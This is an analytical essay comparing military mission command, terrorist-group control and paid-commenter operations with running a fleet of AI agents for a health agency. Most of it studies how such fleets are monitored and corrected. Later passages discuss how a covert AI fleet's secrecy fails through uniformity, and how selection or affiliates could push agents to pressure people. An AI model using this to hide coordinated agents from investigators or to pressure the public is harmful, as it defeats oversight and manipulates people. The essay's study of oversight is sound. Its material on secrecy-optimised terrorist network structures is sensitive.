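*Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, builds on this distinction. Under detailed command, information flows up to decision-makers and explicit orders flow down. Under mission command, the people nearest the events decide more for themselves, so the organisation can work with less certainty at the top.

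Tight control can be a sensible response to unreliable subordinates. Smith explains in *Network Centric Warfare, Command, and the Nature of War* that soldiers in the armies of Frederick the Great's time moved in close formation partly because they might otherwise desert. Commanders could not trust them to forage, so an army had to stay near its supply depots. This control limited how far the army could operate, but looser control might have left it with few soldiers.

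The air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War is a modern example of centralised command. A single plan, the air tasking order, matched the coalition's aircraft to their targets. *The Command or Control Dilemma* (Roman, 1997) criticises the hierarchy behind this order, which ran to 5,000 pages and took 72 hours to plan and carry out. General Merrill McPeak, then head of the US Air Force, complained: "We have hitched our jets to a hot air balloon." Roman cites General Gordon Sullivan, a former US Army chief of staff, who observed that in that war battlefield information arrived almost in real time and commanders needed only hours to decide. Yet a pilot could take off against a target that planners had chosen days earlier. The delay mattered little for a fixed target such as a bridge, but a mobile missile launcher could have moved by the time the pilot arrived.

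But the coalition won that air war overwhelmingly. A central plan also helped it share out refuelling aircraft and keep crowded airspace safe, and even the Army's manual allows central control for such close coordination. The case shows that centralisation caused delay, but not that giving squadrons more freedom would have produced better results.

The manual's main example of delegated command is from the American Civil War. On 4 April 1864 Ulysses Grant, who commanded all the Union armies, wrote to William Sherman that the armies would move together in the coming campaign. Sherman was to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, get as far into enemy country as he could and damage the war resources there. Grant said he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but asked for Sherman's plan as early as possible.

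Sherman replied six days later with a plan. He also told Grant he had inferred from Grant's design that he must keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. Armies now call such a reply a backbrief. The reply let Grant check Sherman's understanding before the troops marched.

Sherman took Atlanta in September but had not destroyed the opposing army. He then proposed leaving that army to another general and marching to the sea, and waited until Grant, after some hesitation, agreed. So the best-known American example of delegation includes a written check at the start and a request for permission when the plan changed. The two generals had also fought together for two years.

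According to Smith, van Creveld's book concludes that no single technology, organisation or method is enough to guarantee even adequate command, so it does not treat delegation as a complete solution.

### Why armies adopt the doctrine and fail to practise it

Shamir attributes the failures to two gaps. An interpretation gap opens when an army rewrites a foreign idea to fit its own culture, so its doctrine differs from the original. A praxis gap opens when the army tries to apply that doctrine in operations while its education, training and personnel policies still reward other habits. Changes in warfare and in relations with civilian leaders widen the praxis gap.

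There is good evidence of both gaps in the US Army. In 2012 it replaced the term "command and control" with "mission command", which then meant a philosophy, a staff function and a technical system. This caused confusion, so the 2019 manual reversed the change. NDU Press (2020) reports that most professionals in the service consider mission command the right approach, so open opposition was not the problem. But in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, the head of the Army's training command, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders partly blamed mandatory training, which had taken away junior leaders' opportunities to lead.

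A fleet can have a praxis gap too. An operator can write "use your initiative" in a system prompt, but the model's habits come largely from the vendor's training. If that training rewarded doing exactly what the user asks, or always producing an answer, that instruction may have little effect.

Stephen Bungay, a management consultant and military historian, gives a more general account in *The Art of Action* (2011). He distinguishes three gaps. The knowledge gap is between what planners would like to know and what they know. The alignment gap is between what they want people to do and what people do. The effects gap is between what they expect actions to achieve and what happens. Managers typically respond by demanding more data, writing more detailed instructions and adding controls, which slows everyone down and often makes matters worse. Bungay recommends stating the intent, having each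 level explain back how it will carry out that intent, and letting people adjust their actions as they go.

These gaps need different remedies in a fleet. If the health agency does not know which rumours are circulating, it has a knowledge gap, and better instructions will not help. If agents offer appointments against orders, it has an alignment gap. If every reply is accurate and people still stay away, it has an effects gap, and stricter compliance would achieve nothing. The classification is useful, but Bungay's evidence is Prussian history and experience with companies, not a controlled test of the advice.

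### What the history can and cannot show

Advocates of mission command have often read Prussian history selectively. The U.S. Army manual traces the idea to the reforms that followed Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena. It dates that defeat to 1809 instead of 1806 and calls the war of 1870 "Franco-Russian" instead of Franco-Prussian. Stahel rejects both this lineage and the idea that mission command had a golden age. During the First World War, the high command went from leaving subordinates to act on their own to bypassing them, according to Task & Purpose. For the Second World War, Stahel relies on the historian Marco Sigg, who studied three German divisions and found that independent action at the lower levels was the exception. A German training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 per cent.

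Sigg found a different problem among senior commanders, who often went well beyond their orders out of ambition, rivalry and resentment of their superiors. Some justified doing what they preferred by claiming to follow an order "to destroy the enemy", an intent broad enough to excuse almost anything. Commanders can also misread an intent sincerely, and it is often hard to tell whether they have, because the line between exceeding an order and acting in its spirit is thin.

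The victories attributed to delegation also had other causes. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2023) recounts that the Russian general Karl Woide, writing after the war of 1870–71, was the first neutral observer to credit Germany's success to the independence of its subordinate leaders. But Germany also mobilised faster, fielded more men and had better artillery. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* cites observers who attributed Ukraine's early tactical superiority over Russia to mission command. But Ukraine was also defending its own territory, with Western weapons and intelligence.

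Better communications weaken the case for delegation further, or at least change it. Between the wars, German officers asked whether radio had removed the need for independence. The divisions Sigg studied suggest that it partly had, because senior officers could lead their subordinates closely. In Vietnam, American commanders circled above firefights in helicopters and directed the company below by radio. Roman regards the temptation to direct subordinates this way as the main danger of information technology. But in laboratory simulations by Alexander Kott, which Smith cites, commanders and staffs with a heavy load of good information tended to misinterpret the situation.

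None of these cases has a control group. To measure the effect of mission command, a historian would need to compare similar units facing similar enemies, with mission orders assigned at random. Instead, commanders delegate more to subordinates who have proved competent, as the Army's manual recommends, and those units would tend to do better even if delegation had no effect. The evidence is also biased because writers tend to call a departure from orders "initiative" if it worked and "disobedience" if it failed. At Königgrätz in 1866, the Prussian prince Frederick Charles attacked before a second Prussian army could reach the field and was in serious trouble until it arrived. If it had arrived too late, few would cite that campaign in favour of independent commanders.

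Case history can still show how delegation works and how it breaks down, and one good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that delegation always or never works. But we cannot use case history to determine how much freedom is best. The health agency could test this more directly by randomly assigning each region to agents with either a statement of intent or detailed instructions.

### Commander's intent for a fleet

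*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) applies these ideas to AI, using an invented mission to show how a commander could set the intent and the bounds while AI-enabled systems carry out parts of the task. The scenario makes the division of labour clear, but it is not evidence that such systems would understand the intent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* defines delegation to include clear intent and the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. In the Army, by contrast, commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it. That rule suits a fleet of AI agents better, since nobody can discipline them or take them to court.

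*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that an agent choosing which sources to consult gains some power over the decision, because it determines what the commander knows. Orchestrators also take over exchanges that staff officers used to handle. In the agency's case, an orchestrator that condenses 200,000 conversations into a daily report largely determines what the staff find out.

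Armies have long addressed this problem with what the Marine Corps chapter calls the directed telescope, a trusted observer who looks at selected events and reports directly to the commander. Overusing these observers can damage subordinates' trust. Agents have no such trust, so the agency can read raw conversations as often as it likes.

Distributing the intent is also far easier than in an army. Every agent can receive the same words at once, with no officer in between to distort them. But shared understanding takes more than the same words, because any short statement leaves gaps. Copies of one model will often fill those gaps in the same way. If "pressure no one" does not settle whether an agent may remind people who said they would think about it, all 5,000 agents may treat such reminders as allowed.

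Human officers with the same training can share errors too. Sigg found that German commanders overestimated their ability to attack in every operation he examined. Still, officers usually differ enough for some to notice a problem. If copies of one model all interpret an order the same way, the agency cannot judge from their agreement whether they have understood it.

The same uniformity makes backbriefs quick. Grant had to learn how each general understood the plan, but the agency can question a few fresh copies and learn much about the rest. It should ask what they would do in specific cases, such as the one about reminders, because a model can paraphrase an intent correctly and still apply it badly.

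An intent can also become outdated. Suppose the agency tells its agents in October to encourage every adult to consider the vaccine, but a shortage in January forces pharmacies to reserve it for people over 65. If nobody updates the instructions, the agents will keep sending younger people to pharmacies that turn them away. The agents have not drifted from their assigned goal, but they no longer do what the agency wants. Comparing old agents with fresh copies would not reveal this, because both would have the same outdated instructions.

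A nurse in a call centre would probably ask a supervisor after the third complaint. An agent may apologise and suggest another pharmacy, and it may never see a third complaint. If 2 per cent of the people who write in say a pharmacy turned them away, the fleet receives 4,000 such reports a day. The average agent has 40 conversations a day and receives fewer than one, so only someone who pools the reports can see the shortage. The agency should therefore write its assumptions into the intent ("this applies while pharmacies can serve all adults") and have agents report anything that contradicts them.

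Agents should also report when they depart from their instructions. If they did so at the 5 per cent rate in the German training document, they would report 10,000 replies a day, ten times what the agency's staff can read. But many of these departures would probably have the same few causes, so software could group them by cause and staff could rule on each cause once.

The rule for doubtful cases needs to change most. Under the Army's manual, a subordinate who is unsure whether to call the commander or seize a fleeting opportunity should act, if the action fits the intent. The manual quotes its 1941 predecessor, under which inaction deserved more severe censure than an error of judgement. This rule makes sense in battle, where communications fail and an enemy exploits every delay. The agency's agents can nearly always reach the centre, and someone who asks about a vaccine can usually wait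 an hour for a nurse. If every agent makes the same wrong guess, it may reach thousands of people in that hour. The agency should therefore reverse the Army's rule for questions of medical fact and have an agent in doubt say so and pass the question on.

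## Terrorist groups and covert cells

An agent that is unsure of an answer can ask the health agency's centre with almost no risk. In a clandestine group, police may intercept any question or order, and may later find any written record. Terrorist groups therefore show the risks that control creates for an operator who has to hide. Researchers have studied these risks using captured documents, memoirs, and maps and mathematical models of who is in contact with whom.

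### The terrorist's dilemma

Terrorist leaders want violence to serve a political end. In *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro (2008) argues that too much violence, or violence against the wrong people, can damage a group's cause as much as too little. Many members disagree. To direct them, leaders have to send instructions, collect reports and punish disobedience. This creates contacts and papers that can lead the authorities to the group. Shapiro, a political scientist at Princeton, later wrote a book about this conflict between security and control, *The Terrorist's Dilemma*.

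Terrorist groups have often kept written records despite the danger that they would be seized. In November 1986 French police seized a large cache of ETA documents at a chair factory, and the French and Spanish police used them in a series of damaging raids on the Basque group. When the French caught one of ETA's top leaders the following year, he was carrying a chart of the group's structure. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) also quotes a letter from the late 1990s in which al-Qaeda's military commander reprimanded an explosives expert for six errors. One was that the expert had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip, booked tickets for 40,000 and kept the rest.

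Shapiro and Siegel collected ninety memoirs by members of 32 groups, the earliest active in the 1880s, to find out how common such paperwork is. Of these, 57 report significant conflicts between leaders and members, 65 describe at least three levels of authority, and 25 mention monitoring or records that could have helped the authorities. The memoirs may understate how common paperwork was, because it is dull to read about. They also come only from people who survived to write, and just eight describe jihadist groups.

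### Why members go their own way

Shapiro distinguishes underlying preferences (what people ultimately want) from induced preferences (what they want to do given what they know and believe). Two people with the same underlying preferences can still choose differently if they have different information or interpret it differently. Shapiro finds three reasons why members of terrorist groups diverge from their leaders.

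One is recruitment, because people who are good at violence often want more of it than is politically useful. Lenin complained about this, and the Provisional IRA repeatedly had trouble with units of combat specialists that pushed for attacks when the organisation wanted to limit them.

People in hiding also cannot easily see the political effects of what they do. During the Islamist uprising in Syria from 1979 to 1982, local cells repeatedly carried out attacks that the leadership abroad opposed. But leaders at the centre are not always more restrained, even when they have more information. Hamas's leaders in Amman at one point authorised attacks while its political leaders in Gaza wanted to lie low.

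The third is isolation. Members of a cell who see few outsiders and depend heavily on one another may come to value action for its own sake, as happened in the Italian Red Brigades.

Leaders and members can disagree even when they have the same information. In 1999 the leader of the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah ordered a regional command to send fighters to the island of Ambon, where Christians and Muslims were fighting. The members resisted for months because they saw the conflict as a political one between locals and migrants.

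The health agency's agents can also develop different induced preferences, or something like them, as their notes accumulate. An agent that mostly hears from frightened parents may become more cautious than one that mostly hears from people who want an appointment. Choosing which versions of the agents to keep is similar to recruitment, and if the agency keeps those that produce the most bookings, it may end up selecting versions that pressure people.

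Commanders who depart from the group's official message can do more damage than ordinary members who do the same. Abrahms and Potter (2015) found in *Explaining Terrorism* that militant groups with weak or missing leadership were more likely to attack civilians. This fits the idea that leaders often restrain their subordinates. But governments hunt the leaders of the most violent groups hardest, which could explain part of the pattern.

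### The price of an order

Leaders and members who agree completely may still need to communicate. In Shapiro's model, the leader knows which course of action is best and the member has only a general idea. This reverses Dessein's set-up, in which the subordinate knew more. If the leader sends a message, the operation's chance of success falls from *l* to *h*, because the authorities may detect the contact. Let *f* be the cost of failure and β the cost of each unit by which the member misses the best course. If the two agree on aims, the leader does better to stay silent whenever the member's own guess would be off by less than

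(*l* − *h*)*f*/(β*l*).

With *l* = 0.8, *h* = 0.6 and both costs equal to 1, this range of tolerated error is 0.25. The health agency has nothing to hide, so *h* equals *l* and the range shrinks to zero. Any correction is then worth sending, as long as the agents can take it in.

Disagreement gives whoever knows more a motive to exaggerate, as in Dessein's model, so the leader's messages become less informative when the leader most needs to steer.

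Threats can help, but only under certain conditions. Shapiro (2013), in *Models of Terrorist Organization*, considers a group that carries out two operations. Suppose a member gains *t* from following their own preference and loses *r* if punished, and δ is how much the second operation counts. An obedient member keeps their place and can do as they like the second time, which is worth δ*t*. The member therefore obeys the first time only if

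*r* ≥ (1 − δ)*t*.

If *t* is 1 and δ is 0.8, a punishment of 0.2 is enough. If the member expects to be caught soon and δ is only 0.3, the punishment must be 0.7. The leader must also be willing to punish members who disobey and keep those who obey, and must gain enough from obedience to justify the risk of contact. If one of these conditions fails, the members may follow their own preferences.

Punishing people can also be dangerous. David Ervine, a former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, told Shapiro that an admiral need not worry about being shot by a sailor coming off watch, but the head of his own organisation did.

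The theory is less helpful on how groups react to pressure from the authorities. In a 2008 paper, Shapiro says many groups centralise during a crackdown and explains why they might. Shapiro and Siegel say groups become flatter and less bureaucratic under pressure, and find their own model consistent with this. Both patterns may occur, in different circumstances, but neither is much of a test of the theory until someone measures those circumstances.

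### How records help to discipline members

Shapiro and Siegel use a second model to explain why leaders would keep records that might send them to prison. In the model, a leader chooses one of two middlemen for each operation. Both middlemen care about money and success, but the better one cares less about money. The leader knows which one is better and gives the chosen middleman a fixed sum. That middleman secretly decides how much to spend on the operation and pockets the rest. Spending more makes success more likely, but luck also matters, so a failure does not prove theft.

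In most principal-agent models, the leader can dismiss anyone who fails and hire someone just as good. A covert group has few people to choose from, so if it dismisses its better middleman, it has to use a worse one.

If nobody remembers past dealings, each middleman does whatever pays best at the time, and the leader always picks the better one. In Shapiro and Siegel's numerical example, even the better middleman keeps all the money, and no operation succeeds.

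Now let the leader remember the previous operation and follow a simple rule. The better middleman stays after a success. After a failure, the leader uses the worse one once and then switches back. The better middleman now has a job to lose and spends much more, so that 87.8 per cent of their operations succeed. If *p* is this success rate and *x* is the share of operations that the better middleman runs in the long run, then *x* = *xp* + (1 − *x*), which gives

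*x* = 1/(2 − *p*).

Here *x* is about 89 per cent. In the other 11 per cent of operations, a middleman steals everything, but the overall success rate still rises from zero to 78 per cent.

The leader must carry out the threat, even though rehiring the better middleman at once would be tempting. If the leader gives in, the middleman concludes that the threat was empty and goes back to stealing in the next operation. According to the *Online appendix to Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, the threat is credible even with a worthless substitute if the better middleman's success rate without discipline is at most δ*p*/(1 + δ), where δ is how much the leader values the next operation relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9 and *p* is 0.65, the limit is about 0.31. A leader who expects to be caught soon has a lower δ and so finds it harder to maintain discipline.

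A leader who keeps longer records can forgive bad luck. Under what Shapiro and Siegel call a gentle trigger, the better middleman loses the job only after two failures in a row. In one of their examples, this middleman succeeds 65 per cent of the time under the strict rule. Under the gentle rule, the rate is 50 per cent normally and 70 per cent after a failure, when the job is at risk. If the substitute always fails, about 52 per cent of operations succeed in the long run under the gentle rule and 48 per cent under the strict rule. If the substitute succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the strict rule is better, with a success rate of 56 per cent compared with 54 per cent. Real groups have used both kinds of rule. The urban wing of Kenya's Mau Mau warned members for a first offence and killed them for a second, while the Greek Cypriot group EOKA imposed death even for breaking under torture.

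The model explains why leaders keep dangerous records and why they go on using people they know are poor operatives. But it assumes that record-keeping does not affect an operation's chance of success, so it shows that records have a benefit, not that the benefit outweighs the danger. Shapiro and Siegel expect more bureaucracy in groups whose operations often fail, whose base is fairly safe, and whose members are capable but not fanatical. They leave testing this prediction to later research.

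### Al-Qaeda in Iraq and the affiliates

Al-Qaeda in Iraq had trouble with its own members early on. In December 2004 it named and disowned people who had taken part in "mugging and looting". In 2005 its senior leaders sent a letter telling a cell in Ramadi to be more careful about whom it killed, warning that otherwise "people will start fighting us in the streets". They also summoned the letter's recipient to a meeting two days later, which meant another risky contact.

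The best-known attempt at restraint was a letter that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote in July 2005 to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led the group in Iraq. American intelligence published the letter that October, and Zarqawi's group called it a fake. Zawahiri questioned the attacks on Shia civilians and urged Zarqawi to stop showing the killing of hostages, because ordinary Muslims would not accept such scenes. Shapiro cites Zawahiri's judgement that the beheadings of 2004 had badly damaged the foreign fighters' reputation among Iraqi Sunnis. Zawahiri also asked Zarqawi for money, so the supposed superior depended on his subordinate. Four months after the letter was written, Zarqawi's group bombed three hotels in Amman and killed about 60 people, most of them Muslims. We cannot know what Zarqawi would have done without the letter, but it gave al-Qaeda's leaders little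 control over him.

After Zarqawi's death in 2006 the organisation became the Islamic State of Iraq. In October 2007 coalition forces raided a site near Sinjar, on the Syrian border, and captured 109 of its documents, mostly from the preceding year. They include signed pledges, receipts, personnel lists and blank forms for tracking weapons. Anyone who received money had to sign for it, then sign again to show how they had spent it. One memo told local leaders to send in their information every week on a flash drive and, for security, to keep none of it themselves.

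The paperwork also became more detailed. A report for the eight weeks to 21 December 2006 groups spending into broad categories such as salaries and guest houses. A report for the 15 days from 27 January to 10 February 2007 lists every payment with its recipient and purpose. Shapiro links this trend to the group's loss of local support from the summer of 2006, which made undisciplined violence and theft more damaging to it. That is plausible, but a growing organisation or a more conscientious administrator could have produced the same trend.

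Shapiro and Siegel acknowledge that the captured papers are not a random sample, and that translators used to government offices may have made them sound more bureaucratic. A deeper problem is that we have these papers because coalition forces found them. A group that kept no records would leave none to capture, so we cannot learn from such evidence how many groups managed without records, or how well.

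Osama bin Laden's later letters show the same trade-off at a greater distance. He lived in Abbottabad, Pakistan, without a telephone or internet connection and relied on couriers. American intelligence found him by tracing one of them. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published 17 documents from the house in *Letters from Abbottabad* (2012). The documents show his frustration with regional affiliates whose attacks killed Muslims and which cared more about local enemies than about the United States. In 2010 he advised the Somali group al-Shabaab not to announce its ties with al-Qaeda. The affiliates had their own money, recruits and wars, so he could rarely compel them to follow his advice.

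### Maps of covert networks

*Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* (Krebs, 2002) uses press reports to map the known contacts among the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001. Their earlier ties formed a long chain, in which two hijackers were on average 4.75 steps apart, a long way for so small a group. A few meetings created short cuts that reduced the average to 2.79. The distance gave some protection, because a captured hijacker might have known few of the others, but it slowed coordination. The meetings sped up coordination but risked exposing the group.

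The wider map adds 18 conspirators, bringing the total to 37 people. Maeno and Ohsawa (2007), in *Analyzing covert social network foundation behind terrorism disaster*, report that these people had an average of 4.6 links each. The network consisted of close-knit clusters joined by a few bridges and had no dominant hub.

Investigators mapped the 9/11 network by starting from people they already knew to be guilty, so they may have missed others. To study this problem, Maeno and Ohsawa simulate communication on the network and delete one conspirator from the records. The group still communicates as before, but an observer now sees two clusters that seem to coordinate without any connection. A researcher could easily conclude that the group is loosely structured when the records are just missing a person.

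Covert groups also differ in how often they need to act. *The efficiency/security trade-off in criminal networks* (Morselli, Giguère and Petit, 2007) compares the 9/11 network with a drug-smuggling ring in Montreal. Smugglers need regular income and cannot wait long between shipments, so they accept a core of people who deal with each other often. Terrorists can wait, so they can spread their contacts more thinly. This explanation is reasonable, but two networks are too few to separate the effect of time from the other differences between smugglers and terrorists. A fleet of agents that answers the public all day has less time between actions than either group.

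Price-fixing conspiracies provide rare evidence about covert groups inside ordinary companies. Baker and Faulkner (1993) reconstructed three such conspiracies among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s in *The Social Organization of Conspiracy*. In laboratory experiments, centralised networks usually handle simple tasks more efficiently than decentralised ones. Yet the conspirators who sold fairly standard products, switchgear and transformers, used decentralised networks, which suggests that they put concealment ahead of efficiency. Those who sold turbines had to process more complicated information and used a more centralised network.

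Executives with more direct contacts were also more likely to be found guilty, presumably because more people could testify against them. This is some of the most direct evidence that contact exposes people, but testimony helped to establish both the contacts and the guilt, so the two are not entirely independent.

There is little other evidence. Fielding (2016), in *The shaping of covert social networks*, points out that researchers have seldom compared covert networks systematically with open ones. Without such comparisons, we cannot tell whether secrecy produced a covert network's structure or whether an open group doing similar work would have had the same one.

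### Secrecy times information

*The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2008), by Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, puts the trade-off into numbers. Take a network of *n* members with *m* links between them. Suppose the authorities detect one member at random and then find everyone linked to that member. Secrecy is the share of the network that stays hidden, which on average is

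*S* = (*n*² − *n* − 2*m*)/*n*².

Information measures how easily members can reach one another. If *T* is the sum of the distances from every member to every other member, then

*I* = *n*(*n* − 1)/*T*.

The information score is 1 divided by the average distance. The meetings on Krebs's map raised the hijackers' score from 0.21 to 0.36.

A network's total score is its secrecy score *S* times its information score *I*, so a network that scores zero on either scores zero overall. John Nash proposed this kind of product in bargaining theory as a fair compromise between two parties, and here it serves as a compromise between secrecy and information.

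In a star network of ten members, one central member is linked to each of the other nine, so secrecy is (100 − 10 − 18)/100 = 0.72. The nine pairs that include the centre are one step apart, and the other 36 are two steps apart. With each pair counted in both directions, the distances add up to *T* = 162, so information is 90/162, or 0.56. The total score is 0.40.

In a ring, each member is linked to two neighbours. Secrecy is 0.70, almost the same as in the star, but messages have further to travel. Information is 90/250 = 0.36 and the score is 0.25. If all ten members are in direct contact, information is 1, but detecting one member exposes everyone, so secrecy and the score are zero.

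The star's victory depends on the assumption that the authorities find every contact of the member they detect. *R/secrecy.R*, a piece of software that implements the measure, includes two alternatives. In one, the authorities find each contact only with some probability. In the other, central members are more likely to be detected in the first place. The total scores change as follows:

| Network of ten | All contacts found | One contact in four found | All contacts found, central members detected more often |
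|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Ring | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |

If the authorities find only a quarter of the contacts, the fully connected network goes from worst to best. According to the formulas, it beats the star whenever the chance of finding a contact is below one half, in any network of more than two members. If central members attract more attention, the star loses most of its lead over the ring. Lindelauf and colleagues find that structures resembling separate cells do best in that case.

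So the best structure for a covert group in this model depends on the risk of exposure, which the model takes as given and which neither the group nor a researcher can observe well.

The measure also overstates a real group's secrecy when investigators miss links between members. The 37-person 9/11 network has an average of 4.6 recorded links per person, which gives a secrecy of 0.85. If investigators had missed a third of the links, the true average would be 6.9 and the true secrecy 0.79.

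### Software agents in place of members

Much of what makes control hard in a terrorist group does not apply to software agents, which have no money or job at stake. The operator can replace a bad agent with a fresh copy, so there is no shortage of recruits and no point in using a poor agent to discipline a good one. An agent will not go to the police in exchange for immunity, but it may reveal its instructions to someone who asks the right questions, and the company that supplies the model may keep its own records.

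Records are still useful for telling bad luck from a real fault. According to the online appendix, a second source of information helps the leader of a human group keep good members who were unlucky and drop bad ones who were lucky. Suppose a program checks all 40 replies that each of the health agency's agents sends in a day, and a sound agent gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Each day, about 37 of 5,000 sound agents will make three or more mistakes by chance. If the agency resets every agent that does so, it will erase about 37 sets of useful notes a day. If it waits for two such days in a row, chance alone will cause a reset only about once every four days across all 5,000. This is the same gentle trigger, used here to diagnose faults rather than to deter.

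Contact is still risky for an operator who hides, because every instruction from the centre and every report back can leave a trace. But avoiding contact makes it harder to notice and correct errors. The health agency does not have this problem because it runs its fleet openly, so it can log everything and invite outsiders to inspect the logs. However, a leak of those logs would expose the medical questions of the people who wrote in.

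Uniformity is a greater danger to a covert fleet than to a covert group of people. Lindelauf and colleagues assume that exposure spreads only along links, so ten members with no contact would have a secrecy of 0.90. But copies of one model may share phrases, arguments and mistakes. An investigator who has identified one agent may recognise the others by these habits even if they have never exchanged a message, and at least one AI-run campaign was detected because of its uniformity. If identifying one agent is enough to identify all the rest, secrecy is zero however few links there are. Central instructions that keep the agents' messages coherent also make those messages more alike.

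Lawful fleets have the same problem with affiliates. Suppose the health agency lets pharmacy chains run some of the agents under its name. A chain earns money from each vaccination, so its staff may gradually adjust the agents to push for bookings. Comparing these agents with fresh copies that use the chain's system prompt would not reveal the change, so the agency would have to compare them with its own agents. It would also need a contract that lets it inspect and withdraw them. The threat of punishment can work on a pharmacy chain because, unlike an agent, it has money and a reputation to lose.

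## Party volunteers and paid commenters

A party headquarters can phone its volunteers without risking police attention, but it cannot fine them and rarely has enough of them to turn any away. Firms that hire people to write comments can fine their staff and turn applicants away. Volunteers have tended to depart from their party's goals because of the kind of people who volunteered, while paid commenters have tended to do so because of how their employers judged them.

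### Volunteers and the voters they met

*Party Activists as Campaign Advertisers* (Enos and Hersh, 2015) treats a campaign's door-to-door work as a principal-agent problem. The candidate is the principal and wants to win over undecided voters, usually with vague messages that offend few people. But the volunteers, who are the agents, tend to be activists and more ideologically extreme than other citizens. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign reportedly recruited 2.3 million volunteers, about one in a hundred American adults.

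Enos and Hersh surveyed that campaign's workers with its cooperation, inviting them when they logged in to the database they used to find voters. The workers who talked to swing voters were demographically unrepresentative and ideologically extreme, cared about atypical issues, and misunderstood what mattered to voters. Observers widely considered this campaign the best at direct contact, so the problem may well have been worse in less skilled campaigns.

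Volunteers' misunderstanding of voters' priorities probably matters more than their extreme views. Volunteers with different priorities can still talk about jobs if they know a voter is worried about jobs, but they have no reason to change the subject if they wrongly assume the voter shares their priorities. The Obama campaigns also encouraged volunteers to tell voters their own reasons for supporting the candidate, which left much of the message to people whose reasons were unusual. Enos and Hersh found little evidence that the campaign solved the problem by controlling its volunteers.

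When strong ideologues are much more willing to volunteer than other supporters, they can make up most of a campaign's volunteers. Suppose 20 per cent of a candidate's supporters hold strong ideological views and 5 per cent of them volunteer, compared with 0.5 per cent of the rest. The strong ideologues then make up 71 per cent of the volunteers, so a campaign that accepted only moderates would lose most of its workforce. *Campaign Principal-Agent Problems* (Chewning, Green and colleagues, 2024) describes the same conflict, in which moderate volunteers are less likely to replace the campaign's message with their own, but a campaign that wants as many hours of work as possible has reason to prefer committed ones.

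The volunteers therefore have a shared bias, although no two of them are copies, and recruiting more of them does not remove it.

The survey measured what workers believed, not what they told voters or how voters reacted. The workers who chose to answer may also have been keener than the rest. Pacific Standard's *When Campaign Volunteers Do More Harm Than Good* therefore overstates the study by presenting it as a finding that some volunteers hurt the campaign. The article also describes canvassing as about the most effective form of campaigning. An unrepresentative volunteer may persuade fewer people than a typical neighbour would, but more than a leaflet would.

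### Commenters with a quota

The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin financed, could choose its writers and tell them what to write. For the magazine article *The Agency*, Chen (2015) interviewed Ludmila Savchuk, who had taken a job there to expose it. In each 12-hour shift, Savchuk had to produce five political posts, ten non-political posts, and 150 to 200 comments on other workers' posts, or one item every three or four minutes without a break. Managers watched post counts and page views closely, and used bonuses and fines to keep people working.

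Savchuk could meet most of this quota without any outsider reading the posts, because comments from colleagues counted towards it. These comments may make a post look popular to an outsider who does see it.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, rewarding those parts draws effort away from the others. Suppose a quick comment takes 3 minutes and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing someone's mind, while a careful reply to a real question takes 15 minutes and has a 1 in 50 chance. In eight hours, one worker can write 160 quick comments and change 0.16 minds on average, while another can write 32 careful replies and change 0.64. A manager who counts posts will rate the first worker five times as highly, even though the second changes four times as many minds.

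The US Justice Department's 2018 indictment of the agency describes closer supervision of the staff who posed as Americans. Managers tracked audience size, likes, comments and reposts, and reviewed what individual writers produced. In September 2016 a reviewer criticised the writer behind a Facebook group called Secured Borders for publishing too few posts against Hillary Clinton, and told the writer it was "imperative to intensify" the criticism. Perhaps posts about immigration had done better with the group's members. If so, attracting an audience and attacking Clinton had become separate aims, and someone had to read the posts to notice, because the audience figures alone would not have shown it.

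King, Pan and Roberts (2017) studied commenters who worked for the Chinese state, in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument*. Their main source was leaked emails from 2013 and 2014 belonging to the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of Ganzhou. Commenters had sent the office copies of their posts as proof of their work, which gave the researchers nearly 44,000 posts of known origin. Most of the commenters were government employees who posted alongside their normal jobs. The researchers found no evidence for the popular belief that the state paid commenters 50 cents a post.

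The researchers sorted the posts by content and found that about 80 per cent were cheerleading, such as praise for China or its revolutionary martyrs. Hardly any argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. The posts came in bursts, often around events that might have led to protests. As a check, the researchers wrote to suspected commenters who were not in the leak and asked whether they did this kind of work. Nearly 60 per cent said yes, about the same share as among the known commenters. The researchers' nationwide estimate of 448 million posts a year is less certain because it extrapolates from one district.

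King, Pan and Roberts conclude that the government wants to distract the public, not to win arguments. The timing supports them, since many offices usually post in a burst only when someone orders it. But the content may have another cause as well. Staff who had to prove that they had posted would have had good reason to write cheerleading even if nobody had told them to avoid arguments, because it is quick to write and safe to show a superior, whereas an argument with a critic takes longer and can go wrong. Slightly more than half of the posts also appeared on government websites, where there were probably few angry people to distract.

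### What staff tell their superiors

*Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (2024), by the investigative outlet VSquare, describes internal papers from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that has run influence operations for the Russian government. VSquare and several other European newsrooms studied the papers, in which the firm claimed 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. Only software could post at that rate, and the figure does not measure how many people read the comments.

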